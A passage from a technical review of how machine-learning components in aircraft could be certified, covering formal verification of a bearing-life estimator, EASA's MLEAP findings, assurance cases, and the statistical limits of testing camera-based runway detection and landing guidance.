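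*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini et al., 2023) combines two methods to verify properties of the bearing network. Abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes bound propagation, can calculate an upper bound on g, and a bound of zero or less proves the property. Falsification by simulation runs the network on many permitted inputs to look for a violation. If the upper bound is above zero and the search finds no violation, the property stays undecided.

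EASA reports that the demonstrations gave "concrete evidence" of how formal methods and statistics can help verify data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It does not state in its summary how many properties the engineers proved, refuted or left undecided. These counts matter because a method that leaves most properties undecided is of little use to an applicant.

Other researchers can at least repeat the exercise, because Collins has published the networks, test data and property generators. Collins first entered them in the 2022 verification competition, described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 100 for a wrong one, a reasonable penalty for an unsound proof. The 2026 competition used 62 problems based on the bearing networks,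 with an average time limit of just under six minutes, and at least 10 of the 13 tools attempted them.

### What a proof around a test point leaves out

The requirement that small disturbances should have small effects applies to every input the network might receive. Kirov and colleagues could not prove this for all inputs at once, so they proved local versions around points in the test dataset. They left experimental evidence that this substitution is sound, and a mathematical limit on the resulting error, for future work.

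The gap could be enormous. With 400 inputs, a box that lets each one vary by ±5% of its full range fills only 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of the input space, so a million boxes would still cover almost none of it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because real bearings produce only a tiny fraction of the conceivable measurements. The value of the proofs therefore depends on whether the data include test points close to every measurement that real bearings produce.

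The disturbances in the benchmark are also narrow because they change at most 16 inputs, which is no more than 4% of the total. All the others keep their recorded values, whereas real sensor noise affects every measurement.

Even a perfect set of robustness and monotonicity proofs could miss a dangerous fault. Suppose a network's estimates are always 100 hours too high. This constant error does not affect how much the estimates change or in which direction, so the network would pass the same robustness and monotonicity checks as an accurate one. An if-then property could expose the fault if its output range were narrow enough. A tutorial from the Toulouse research institute ANITI (2026) on verifying networks that predict quantities includes over-estimation as a separate property.

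Verifiers can also report violations that could never happen. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Liu describes how engineers usually approximate the ODD by taking the range of each input separately, which ignores how the inputs are related. If two sensors both read between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, then 81% of the square formed by their ranges contains combinations that do not occur, and a counterexample found there is meaningless for certification.

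Liu, also at Collins, proposes instead using the convex hull of the data, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the recorded points. Leading verification tools can handle such regions directly. In the two-sensor example, the hull would remove nearly all the impossible combinations. It would also exclude any real condition outside the recorded data, so the proof would depend even more on having collected enough. ANITI cautions that such shapes are practical only when there are few inputs.

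Formal verification has already exposed real faults. Cofer describes how Collins used the tool Marabou to analyse a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. The analysis found that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, as expected, but did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An applicant could have used that result to correct the network long before seeking approval.

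EASA's main reservation about ForMuLA's methods was that the tools needed further development to handle large networks with many inputs. Cofer concluded from this in 2023 that engineers could test networks for level D functions as black boxes, since existing rules demand little evidence about internal workings at that level. In Cofer's view, networks with a few numerical inputs might qualify for levels up to A if the applicant followed a full learning-assurance process and justified the absence of unintended behaviour, but complex networks could not yet meet those requirements.

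The proposal for simple networks goes well beyond the draft standard, which stops at level C. The proposal is plausible for something like a fully checked collision-avoidance table. The bearing network is harder to classify because its inputs are ordinary sensor readings, but there are hundreds of them.

### MLEAP's applications and targets

MLEAP ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget of €1,457,400, according to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)* fact sheet. The consortium was Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a small company that sells software for verifying neural networks. Its task was to find practical means of compliance with EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including how to show that data are complete and representative and that a model generalises and is robust.

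*MLEAP Final Report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, uses three applications. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10% of words wrong despite noise, fast speech and accents, including French and Chinese. The second looks for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. The third imitates the ACAS Xu tables and should fit them completely. The executive summary does not report whether any of the models met its target.

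The targets would need more work before an authority could use them. If each of the six words in "Descend flight level one two zero" had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, 47% of such instructions would contain an error, and a wrong digit could send an aircraft to the wrong altitude.

Galibert and colleagues describe the aim of damage inspection as finding all or most of the damage, but accuracy does not measure this. If 2% of the pictures show damage, a system that never reports damage is 98% accurate. They recognise the general problem, and ask what 95% accuracy means and how the 5% of errors are distributed.

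### Complete data, with no way to measure it

MLEAP's researchers identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative, and reviewed over 80 publications and tools. They tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, then on larger ones they knew well, and finally on the aviation applications. This work produced a selection grid that helps developers choose a method for their kind of data.

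None of the methods could measure completeness or representativeness directly. Hardly any tools exist for this, so the researchers had to adapt general measures, such as entropy (how varied the data are) and the similarity between samples. No method could isolate any of the factors they had identified, and experts had to interpret every result carefully. The methods gave useful information about tables and images, but the experiments on speech produced nothing helpful.

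Better software cannot fix this, because measuring how many of the conditions found in reality a dataset covers requires knowing all of those conditions, and for most applications nobody does. ACAS Xu is an exception because its table has a finite number of entries. For pictures of aircraft damage, a developer can count the examples of each known type but cannot count the types that nobody has thought of.

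Galibert and colleagues recommend using the ODD to specify which data to collect and the trained model's errors to find where more are needed. They judged few of the methods useless, and consider the approach reasonably developed for classification but much less so for transcription. They stress that their advice is not prescriptive. An applicant who follows the grid will have a structured justification, but will still have to persuade the authority that the data are sufficient.

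### Generalisation bounds that fail for deep networks

The researchers compared several ways of calculating generalisation bounds on small models, then applied some of them to the aviation applications. The bounds for moderately sized networks were precise enough to give some confidence that the test results would hold on new data, but those for deep networks were inconclusive.

A network with an inconclusive bound may still generalise well. A guarantee that the error rate is below 100%, for instance, would be true of every network. Some measures based on the size of a network's weights were misleading, because they tended to give better scores to networks that generalised less well.

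The researchers also tried two ways to compensate for unbalanced data in ACAS Xu, where some advisories are much rarer than others. Neither clearly improved generalisation, although they may have made the model more stable.

Where the bounds fail, Galibert and colleagues recommend combining other evidence, such as statistical hypothesis tests, simulations, analysis of individual errors and conformal prediction. In conformal prediction, the system outputs a set of possible answers, sized to include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 95%. The bearing estimator could give a range of hours instead of a single figure. Like the bounds, this guarantee holds only if new data resemble the data used to set it up, so it cannot replace evidence about the dataset.

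Collins has since worked on bounding the generalisation error with mathematical certainty instead of a stated level of confidence, using a formal method that Clavière presents in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*. The method would help with inputs that lie between test points, but the certainty applies only within the domain the engineers have defined.

### Choosing between tests, proofs and experts

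For robustness, MLEAP compared statistical tests, formal methods and what it calls empirical methods, which rely on expert judgement, for example in field trials. The table summarises the consortium's assessment, in which relevance concerns which parts of an input led to an output, and reachability concerns which situations a system can get into over time.

| What the engineers want to assess | Empirical methods | Statistical methods | Formal methods |
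|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training procedure | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, as the procedure is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained or installed model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Bias and variance | Poorly suited | Suitable | Poorly suited |
| Robustness in rare situations | Only for specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistics |
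| Relevance | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable alongside expert judgement |
| Reachability | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Large models | Needs human effort | Feasible by sampling | Feasible, but only locally |

Galibert and colleagues label these judgements "a priori", so they are expectations about types of method, not scores from the experiments. Numalis, a member of the consortium, also sells a tool based on abstract interpretation, so it had a commercial interest in how formal methods were rated. However, the assessment does not look especially favourable to formal methods. Galibert and colleagues acknowledge that most properties can be proved only near individual inputs, that few tools can handle large networks and that most tools are still academic.

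The consortium concluded that applicants should combine methods, and would consider relying on empirical methods alone only when criticality is low. For the bearing estimator, statistics could show how often the estimate is wrong by more than 50 hours. Formal methods could show that noise does not make the estimate jump suddenly near the recorded cases, and mechanics could check whether the estimates make sense for bearings they have taken apart.

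MLEAP combined its findings into a six-step development procedure based on EASA's W-shaped process. Developers first assess the data, then return to collect more if the trained model misses its objectives. EASA (2024) used the early findings in Issue 02 of its concept paper and planned to use the final report in rulemaking and in its work on the joint standard. The project delivered tested advice and a procedure, but no agreed threshold at which an authority would have to accept the evidence.

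### Turning the evidence into an assurance case

No single method is sufficient, so an applicant needs an argument that connects the evidence from several methods. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, explains how to build one. It divides the work into six stages and provides an argument pattern for each, which developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The table uses invented figures to show what a case for the bearing estimator might contain.

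| Stage | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Late replacement is the main hazard to which the estimator could contribute | Hazard assessment, description of how mechanics use the estimate |
| Safety requirements | Estimates more than 50 hours too high are acceptable in at most 1 case in 1,000 | Analysis of bearing failures and inspection intervals |
| Data | The recorded bearings represent those in service | Comparison with the ODD, records of where the data came from |
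| Training | The developers had sound reasons for choosing this model | Training records, comparison with alternatives |
| Verification | The trained network meets the safety requirements | Tests on separate data, proofs of robustness and monotonicity |
| Deployment | The installed estimator meets them too | Tests on the final system, monitoring in service |

The proofs support only part of one row, and even there they do not establish the figure of 1 in 1,000, because they give no information about how often large errors occur.

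AMLAS also requires the verification evidence to cover the relevant kinds of variation and their combinations, and developers must report it in terms that mean something to a safety engineer. Developers who use a formal model must show that it is valid. A proof that the estimate moves by less than 50 hours when 16 measurements vary by 5% would not meet these requirements by itself. The developers would also have to explain why real noise stays within those limits and how a 50-hour error would affect the inspection schedule.

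### When a tidy case hides weak evidence

Critics of assurance cases object that a good structure can make poor evidence look convincing. Reviewers can check that every claim has a document attached without asking whether the documents establish the claims. People who write a case also usually want it to succeed, so they look for evidence that supports it rather than reasons to doubt it.

In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the work on the safety case missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

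Machine learning makes it easier to leave unfavourable evidence out of an assurance case by accident. AMLAS cites ACAS Xu as an example of formal verification, in which engineers used solvers to ensure that regions of alerts were uniform and free of inconsistencies. In an assurance case, that description could look like strong support for a safety claim. A reviewer who read only that would not learn that Katz and colleagues' well-known study of the prototype left some properties undecided, or that Bak and Tran later found encounters in which the prototype's advice led to a collision.

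There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) has compiled the evidence that is relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but an authority cannot determine from this list how much is sufficient for a given level of criticality. Two applicants could supply every item on the list with evidence of very different strength.

Defenders of explicit cases can reply that evidence can be weak whether or not anyone writes down the argument. DO-178C also rests on an argument, which researchers had to reconstruct years later. With an explicit case, a reviewer can go straight to the row on data, for example, and ask how many bearings failed during the recordings. This is a good answer if the reviewer is independent and has the time and expertise to look for flaws, but the Nimrod case had an explicit structure and didn't get that scrutiny.

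Another reply is to quantify the claims. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a "dynamic" assurance case, in which software calculates the uncertainty in selected properties while the system runs. The researchers applied the method to an aviation platform with a deep convolutional network and found it feasible.

Putting numbers on an argument can reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a diagram. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. But somebody has to justify the 5%, and a precise figure based on unrepresentative data would make the problem worse. The researchers acknowledge that they still have to provide assurance for the measures themselves. For now, quantification looks more useful for monitoring a system in service than for proving that it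 should be approved.

### Other programmes and what they have delivered

The DEEL project in Toulouse brought together researchers and engineers to study dependable and explainable machine learning. Its certification group produced the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which examines the obstacles to certification in aviation, railways and cars. The joint standards group published its statement of concerns at about the same time, and both documents mainly helped people agree on what the problems were.

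ANITI's work has moved closer to usable tools. Its 2026 tutorial teaches engineers to verify networks with a program called DECOMON, including networks that predict quantities, classify inputs or detect objects. It also presents a method that assumes disturbances follow a known distribution, such as uniform noise, instead of allowing for the worst possible disturbance. Engineers can then certify disturbances about 1.8 to 3.5 times as large, with at least 99.99% confidence. This method may suit a maintenance aid if the noise really follows the assumed distribution, but it would be a poor choice where an adversary or a faulty sensor could produce the worst case.

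Ducoffe's work concerns surrogates, which are networks that replace slower calculations. They are promising candidates for verification because the original calculation provides correct answers to compare them against, as the ACAS Xu table did.

Confiance.ai, a French national programme whose founders include Thales and the research institute SystemX, has produced an online body of knowledge about engineering trustworthy AI. Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* takes its diagram of the W-shaped process from that body of knowledge. Thales adds a layer of "algorithm engineering" between designing the whole system and writing the software, where engineers turn system requirements into measurable requirements for the model, such as a limit on its worst credible error.

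The lifecycle also covers symbolic AI. Thales distinguishes simple rule-based systems, which existing standards can handle, from complex reasoning systems that need the new layer. Its process resembles the draft standard, as expected given that Thales co-chairs the European half of the joint standards group with Airbus. The document shows that a major supplier has worked out how to organise such a development, but not that an authority has accepted the result.

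TrustME, the newest of these programmes, concerns AI in factories. Airbus leads the project's seven partners. The total budget is €15 million, about ten times MLEAP's, and the project is scheduled to run from December 2025 to May 2029. Existing EASA guidance deals mainly with systems aboard aircraft, so the partners want to develop a way to certify AI used in production. This affects airworthiness too, because if an inspection system misses a crack, a defective part can end up on an aircraft.

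The partners plan a shared platform that records where data came from, tracks every version of a model and generates reports for auditors. They will test it in laboratories on tasks such as fuselage assembly. According to its *TrustME* page, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing modules for automated verification, along with new measures of robustness and stability for models that developers adapt from one task to another. A year into the project, both organisations still describe only plans and report no results from a production line.

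## Runway detection by camera and the limits of statistical evidence

Engineers could specify how the bearing estimator should respond to changes in its sensor readings, but nobody can do this for runway detection from camera images. A 12-megapixel colour image contains about 37 million numbers, and those numbers change when the same runway is seen in haze, after rain or with the sun behind it. No provable property therefore covers the whole task, and most of the evidence has to come from counting errors on sample images.

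Formal methods do not help much with images this large. Collins presented a method on MathWorks for proving a limit on a network's error. The method checks the input space region by region and suits functions with a few bounded inputs. Even a small colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 inputs, and splitting each input's range in two would create about 10¹⁴⁸⁰⁰ regions.

### A landing system without a definition of "runway"

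The most detailed public example comes from a project that the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss company, ran from September 2020 to September 2021. The project's report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021), describes a landing aid for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility. According to a figure cited in the report, 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. A camera could also guide a pilot when GPS fails, a use that AVweb (2022) highlighted when the FAA released the report in May 2022.

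The system works in five steps:

1. A forward-facing camera takes six images a second.
2. A neural network finds runways in each image, and conventional software tracks them from one image to the next.
3. Another network examines a crop of 128 by 128 pixels around the chosen runway. It estimates six quantities that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the angle between its sides.
4. A formula converts these quantities into the aircraft's position and orientation. It needs the runway's width from a database, because a narrow runway nearby can look like a wide one further away.
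5. A Kalman filter smooths the result by combining each measurement with a prediction of the aircraft's movement.

The network in step 3 consists of four networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each estimates its own uncertainty, and the system treats disagreement among them as additional uncertainty.

One sample requirement is that the software "shall output runway geometry corresponding to a runway within the image", but it does not define "runway". Other requirements limit the distance to between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles and set ranges for brightness, contrast and sharpness, but a picture of a river could satisfy all the image limits. In practice, trained annotators determine what counts as a runway when they label the images, spending about 20 seconds on each.

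The same network, with the same error rate, needs more assurance if the aircraft acts on its output than if a pilot does. Balduzzi and colleagues classify wrong guidance without a warning as major when a pilot is flying, because the pilot can see the runway and correct the approach. The guidance function then needs level C. If the aircraft lands itself, the same error could cause it to fly into the ground, so the function needs level A.

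### The studies of 2020 to 2023

EASA and Daedalean began with *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN), a ten-month project that ended in March 2020. It used landing guidance as its example and introduced the W-shaped development process, which the draft European rules still use. Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the project also outlined failure tolerances and dataset sizes for different safety levels. EASA cautioned that the work relied on certain assumptions and a specific use case, and planned to generalise it.

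The second study ran from July 2020 to May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024; a reissue with an added appendix) changed the example to a camera that detects other aircraft. It also examined topics that the first study had left out or treated briefly, including explainability, the move to aircraft hardware, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Both CoDANN studies were mainly about method, which the FAA project then tried on a working system.

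For that project, Daedalean used more than 200,000 annotated real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus over 30,000 synthetic ones. The team checked the network on validation sets of about 2,000 images each, including one set from runways absent from the training data. It did not collect a separate test set, partly because of the cost and partly because the system was still being designed.

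Balduzzi and colleagues also measured how well the data covered the possible positions of the aircraft. They divided the positions into 1,000 boxes and found images in about 700. Most of the empty boxes represented positions that are dangerous to fly. The data also had no images of desert backgrounds or runways wider than 50 metres, and too few of bad weather.

On 31 March 2021 a Cessna 182 flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA staff observing. On the first, the camera system gave guidance from 1.9 nautical miles and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the approach. At one runway absent from the training data, it worked on two of the four approaches. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view, and the system withheld guidance because its uncertainty was too high. Between airports it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. In the evening,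 FAA pilots could see a runway that the system failed to detect.

Xwing, a company developing autonomous cargo aircraft, went further and compared an estimated failure probability with a safety target. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, treat the network as a black box and argue that its performance matters more than its internal workings. They had 35,997 images, 5,000 of them synthetic. They reserved 3,488 images from nine flights as a certification set that the developers never saw, and put all images from any one landing in the same set.

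Durand and colleagues aimed for level C, with at most one failure to detect the runway in 10,000 approaches. An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation chose simulated cases near the boundary between success and failure, then fitted a simpler model to estimate the overall probability of failure. After 33 iterations, the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the target. The team stopped the algorithm early, partly to show what an applicant could do next. One option was to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performed better.

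One weakness in the comparison with the target is that each simulated case was a single combination of distance and descent angle, whereas a real approach passes through every distance in turn. The estimate is therefore closer to a failure probability per image than per approach. It also depends on the simulated images resembling real ones, which would need separate evidence.

In an old roadmap, Daedalean planned landing guidance at level C for 2023 and at level B for 2024. In 2025, EASA's stated position and the joint industry standard still excluded machine learning at level B.

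### What a number of test images can prove

The simplest generalisation bound, mentioned earlier, follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent test images, the inequality limits the probability that the true error rate e exceeds the measured rate ê by t or more:

P(e − ê ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives

t = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The true error rate therefore exceeds the measured one by at most t, with confidence 1 − δ. For 100,000 images and δ = 0.001, t is about 0.006. Reducing t to 0.0006 would take ten million images.

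If the network makes no errors on the test images, a tighter limit applies. A network with error rate p gets all n independent images right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This probability falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, or 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 images.

The same reasoning applies to approaches. If all 18 approaches in Florida had succeeded, the 95% limit on the failure rate would still have been about 15%. Showing Xwing's target of one failure in 10,000 approaches would take about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Its cargo airline made over 400 flights a week, so recording every landing could have supplied that number in about 75 weeks. This amount of data is realistic to collect, though a single failure would increase the number of approaches needed.

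For a failure rate per hour, the number of failure-free hours needed at 95% confidence is 3 divided by the permitted rate. The last column of the table assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 11 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 years |
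| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 30,000 years |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. A significant change to the network would also restart the count of hours, unless the applicant could justify reusing the earlier evidence. Flight experience alone could therefore support a minor function and perhaps a major one, but not the two more severe classes.

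Conventional software could not pass such a test either, but it can rely on development assurance instead. Development assurance provides much weaker evidence for a runway detector, so more of the case depends on statistics.

### Why video frames are not independent tests

The calculations assume that each test image provides new information. At six images a second, consecutive frames look almost the same, so a network that misreads one will often misread the next.

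Balduzzi and colleagues found that errors in the runway quantities stayed correlated for about three seconds, or 18 images, averaged over the training approaches. They estimated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view. Because of the correlation, these images would provide only as much evidence as about 55,000 independent ones, and the statistical margin would be about four times as wide as it would be for a million independent images.

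Some errors last far longer than three seconds. On one validation runway, the network's estimates were consistently biased, probably because of too little training data. Testing on another thousand images of that runway would mostly have repeated the same error. Balduzzi and colleagues left the runway out when they calculated their generalisation guarantees, because it would have skewed the later analysis. They disclosed this decision, but it excluded the kind of error an authority would most want to know about.

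The relevant sample size therefore depends on the question. If the question is whether the network will work at an unfamiliar airport, the sample size is the number of airports. Even if all 14 airports had been independent tests and the network had succeeded at each, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of airports where it fails would be 19%.

Durand and colleagues avoid part of this problem by training on all 65 airports where Xwing's airline operated, an approach they call "healthy" overfitting. This is sensible for a cargo operator with fixed routes, because the network no longer has to generalise to unknown runways. It still has to work in new weather and with repainted markings and construction work, and the evidence would not apply to another airline's routes.

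### From errors per image to failures per hour

An approach from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles at 70 knots takes about 87 seconds and produces about 520 images. Suppose the network misreads 1% of images. If the errors are scattered at random, a typical approach contains about five errors, and the filter can remove most of them. If the errors all come from bad lighting that lasts for whole approaches, the network misreads every image in one approach out of 100 and none in the other 99. The error rate per image is the same in both cases, but only the second is likely to endanger the aircraft.

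*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives the network's performance requirements from the system's safety target. Its example system warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign if enough of them contain a detection. The target probability of missing a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, after allowing for two signs per flight.

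Suppose confirmation takes six detections and the network misses the sign in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least seven misses in 12 images is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the target. But if glare that hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the probability is 10%, which is 500 times the target. An applicant therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how often they occur.

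A frozen network makes the same mistake each time it is given the same image, so Pai attributes its failure probability to the variety of images it receives. Any figure therefore applies only to a particular mix of airports, lighting and weather. Converting that figure to a probability per hour also requires the number of approaches per flight and how long the system is in use. According to Pai, current guidance does not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement for a network from a safety objective.

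### Smaller numbers through stronger assumptions

Engineers can get tighter limits by assuming more about the errors. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each error, divided by the network's estimate of its uncertainty, follows a normal distribution. For illustration, they also assumed that a million test images would give the same results as their much smaller validation data. Under these assumptions, they could determine the average error to within 0.03 predicted standard deviations, with very high confidence.

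Under a normal distribution, an error of more than six standard deviations occurs about twice in a billion cases. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the real errors were approximately normal but departed from normality mostly at the extremes, where dangerous errors lie. A few thousand images are too few to establish how often such rare errors occur.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certification scheme modelled on aviation, in which an authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A tool called RoMA then makes many small random changes to an input, records the network's highest score for a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal distribution to these scores. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

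On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA came within 1% of exact results and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal distribution does not always fit. RoMA is useful for measuring sensitivity to noise, but altering known runway images cannot show how a network handles an airport it has never seen. Agreement within 1% is also weak evidence for a claimed failure rate of one in 100,000.

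Bounds derived from a network's structure and training require fewer test images, but they are usually very loose. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a method that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy for an image classifier that scored 65% in validation. MLEAP later found such bounds inconclusive for deep networks too.

### Images from outside the operational design domain

All these limits apply only to images like those in the test. Outside the ODD, the network still produces an output, and there may be no statistical evidence about whether it is right. If a share q of the images in service comes from outside the ODD, and a monitor fails to catch a share m of those, then

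total error rate ≤ error rate inside the ODD + q × m

This assumes the worst case, in which the network is wrong on every unfamiliar image the monitor misses. Suppose the error rate inside the ODD is 10⁻⁵ and one image in 1,000 comes from outside it. Without a monitor, the total error rate could be about 10⁻³, so the testing inside the ODD would hardly matter. A monitor that catches 99% of unfamiliar images would reduce the total to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

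Daedalean's monitor rejects an image when the four networks' combined uncertainty is too high. At the chosen threshold, the results imply that it accepted 96.4% of valid runway images and that 98.6% of the images it accepted were valid. The invalid images in this test were false detections collected during flights, so the result applies mainly to a known kind of mistake. The monitor was unfinished and switched off during the Florida flights, so they did not show whether it would have rejected the river with two bridges.

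False alarms also matter. Many of the valid images the monitor wrongly rejected showed runways very far away or very close. Losing guidance far out may only delay its use, but losing it just before touchdown gives the pilot or autopilot little time to respond.

More recent work estimates uncertainty in greater detail. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a network that locates known points on a runway, such as its corners, and predicts the uncertainty of each location. The paper combines this network with an algorithm for detecting outliers. Four corners supply eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so a misplaced corner may conflict with the others.

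A geometric check of this kind could catch many errors, but it could also accept the wrong parallel runway, which has four consistent corners too. Confusing the two is still common. In a 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, a runway detector found 91% of the runways, and 93% of its detections were correct. CMU's *Methods and Results* reports that most false detections involved very distant runways or another runway at the same airport.

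Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are useful because they can prompt a pilot to take over, but an applicant would find it much harder to justify a specific value of m in the safety calculation. That would require a representative sample of situations nobody has anticipated, and a collection of known unusual situations is a poor substitute.

### Filtering over time

Combining many images works well against random noise. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated the probability that Daedalean's system would lose a runway during five minutes of tracking if the network missed it in 10% of images. The probability is about 1.6% if the system stops tracking after five consecutive misses, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ if it stops after ten.

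These figures assume that misses are independent. If the network still missed 10% of images overall, but had a 90% chance of missing the next image after each miss, a five-minute track of 1,800 images would contain about 18 separate runs of misses, and 39% of them would last for at least ten images. The system would then lose the runway about seven times per track on average, compared with once in six million tracks if misses were independent, even though the error rate per image is the same.

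The Kalman filter has the same limitation. In 20 simulations of each of two sample approaches, it removed the large errors that remained after simpler smoothing. But the team simulated errors as independent from frame to frame, even though it had measured correlations lasting about three seconds. Balduzzi and colleagues say a complete analysis should include these correlations.

Smoothing does not remove a constant error. The database width for one Florida runway was slightly wrong, so the system consistently underestimated distance and altitude. If the recorded width is 5% too small, both estimates are 5% too low in every image, and the sequence of estimates still looks smooth. Filtering works well against noise, but an applicant needs separate evidence that persistent errors are rare enough.

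### Comparison with other sensors

A different kind of sensor can reveal persistent errors in the camera's position estimate. In Xwing's design, the aircraft compares this estimate with GPS and inertial navigation, and with the instrument landing system, which uses radio signals from the ground. Fog and glare do not affect these systems the way they affect a camera.

If the camera gives dangerously wrong guidance once in 10,000 approaches, and an independent monitor misses the error once in 100,000 times, undetected wrong guidance occurs once in a billion approaches. If a shared cause disables the monitor in one of every 1,000 camera failures, that rate is about 100 times higher. One possible shared cause is the runway database. The camera system needs the runway's width, while satellite guidance needs its coordinates, and construction work could make both out of date.

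The comparison also requires the other sensor to be working. One goal of the FAA project was to provide a backup for GPS, so the camera might be most needed when GPS is unavailable to check it. A ground-based radio system could check the camera instead, but many small airfields don't have one.

Several cameras provide less independence than several kinds of sensor. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical level A system for the FAA. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings and helps steer the aircraft towards the runway's centre line after touchdown. Three cameras protect against a broken lens, but low sun or standing water could mislead all of them. Daedalean's four networks are even more alike, because they use the same image and design.

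Paul and colleagues build their safety argument on the Overarching Properties instead of the usual software objectives. They consider the results promising but say the approach needs more work to be robust and practical. An applicant can learn from their argument what evidence a level A system would need, but not whether anyone can collect it.

Using dissimilar sensors is the strongest of these replies. They can catch errors invisible in the images, and engineers can assess much of the other equipment with established methods. If the system only advises a pilot, the pilot can check it in a similar way by looking at the runway when visibility is good.

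### Proofs that assume a bounded perception error

Another option is to prove that the aircraft stays safe as long as the camera's error is below a stated limit. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois calls such a limit a perception contract. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 miles per hour below the speed limit will never speed.

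For a landing aircraft, let x be its distance in metres to one side of the centre line. The camera measures x with an error d of at most b metres. At each step the controller corrects a fifth of the measured distance, and wind pushes the aircraft sideways by w, which is at most 1 metre. The new distance is

x′ = x − 0.2(x + d) + w

Suppose the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line. After one step, its distance is at most 0.8 × 10 + 0.2b + 1 metres, which is no more than 10 if b is at most 5. The same argument applies to every later step, so the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centre line as long as the camera's error never exceeds 5 metres.

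This proof does not involve pixels or depend on the network's size. It also turns the vague task of recognising a runway into a measurable requirement, which is what the FAA wants applicants to write. If engineers change the network, the proof remains valid and they only have to recheck the error limit.

It is hard to show that the network stays within the limit. Mitra's group offers a statistical guarantee of this, so the problems with sampling apply here too. Suppose the probability of breaking the 5-metre limit must stay below 10⁻⁴ per approach. With 520 images in an approach, a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per image is low enough, even if the errors cluster. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 16 million independent test images without a violation. The test would need fewer images if the controller tolerated brief violations, but the controller's proof would be more complicated.

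Quanta Magazine reported in January 2024 that the company Sierra Nevada was testing the method as a way to land drones on an aircraft carrier. Boeing had found in simulation that the method improved alignment with the runway and planned to try it on an experimental aircraft. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing considered the uncertainty in the estimates one of the biggest challenges, because most errors occur where people wrongly think they know the answer.

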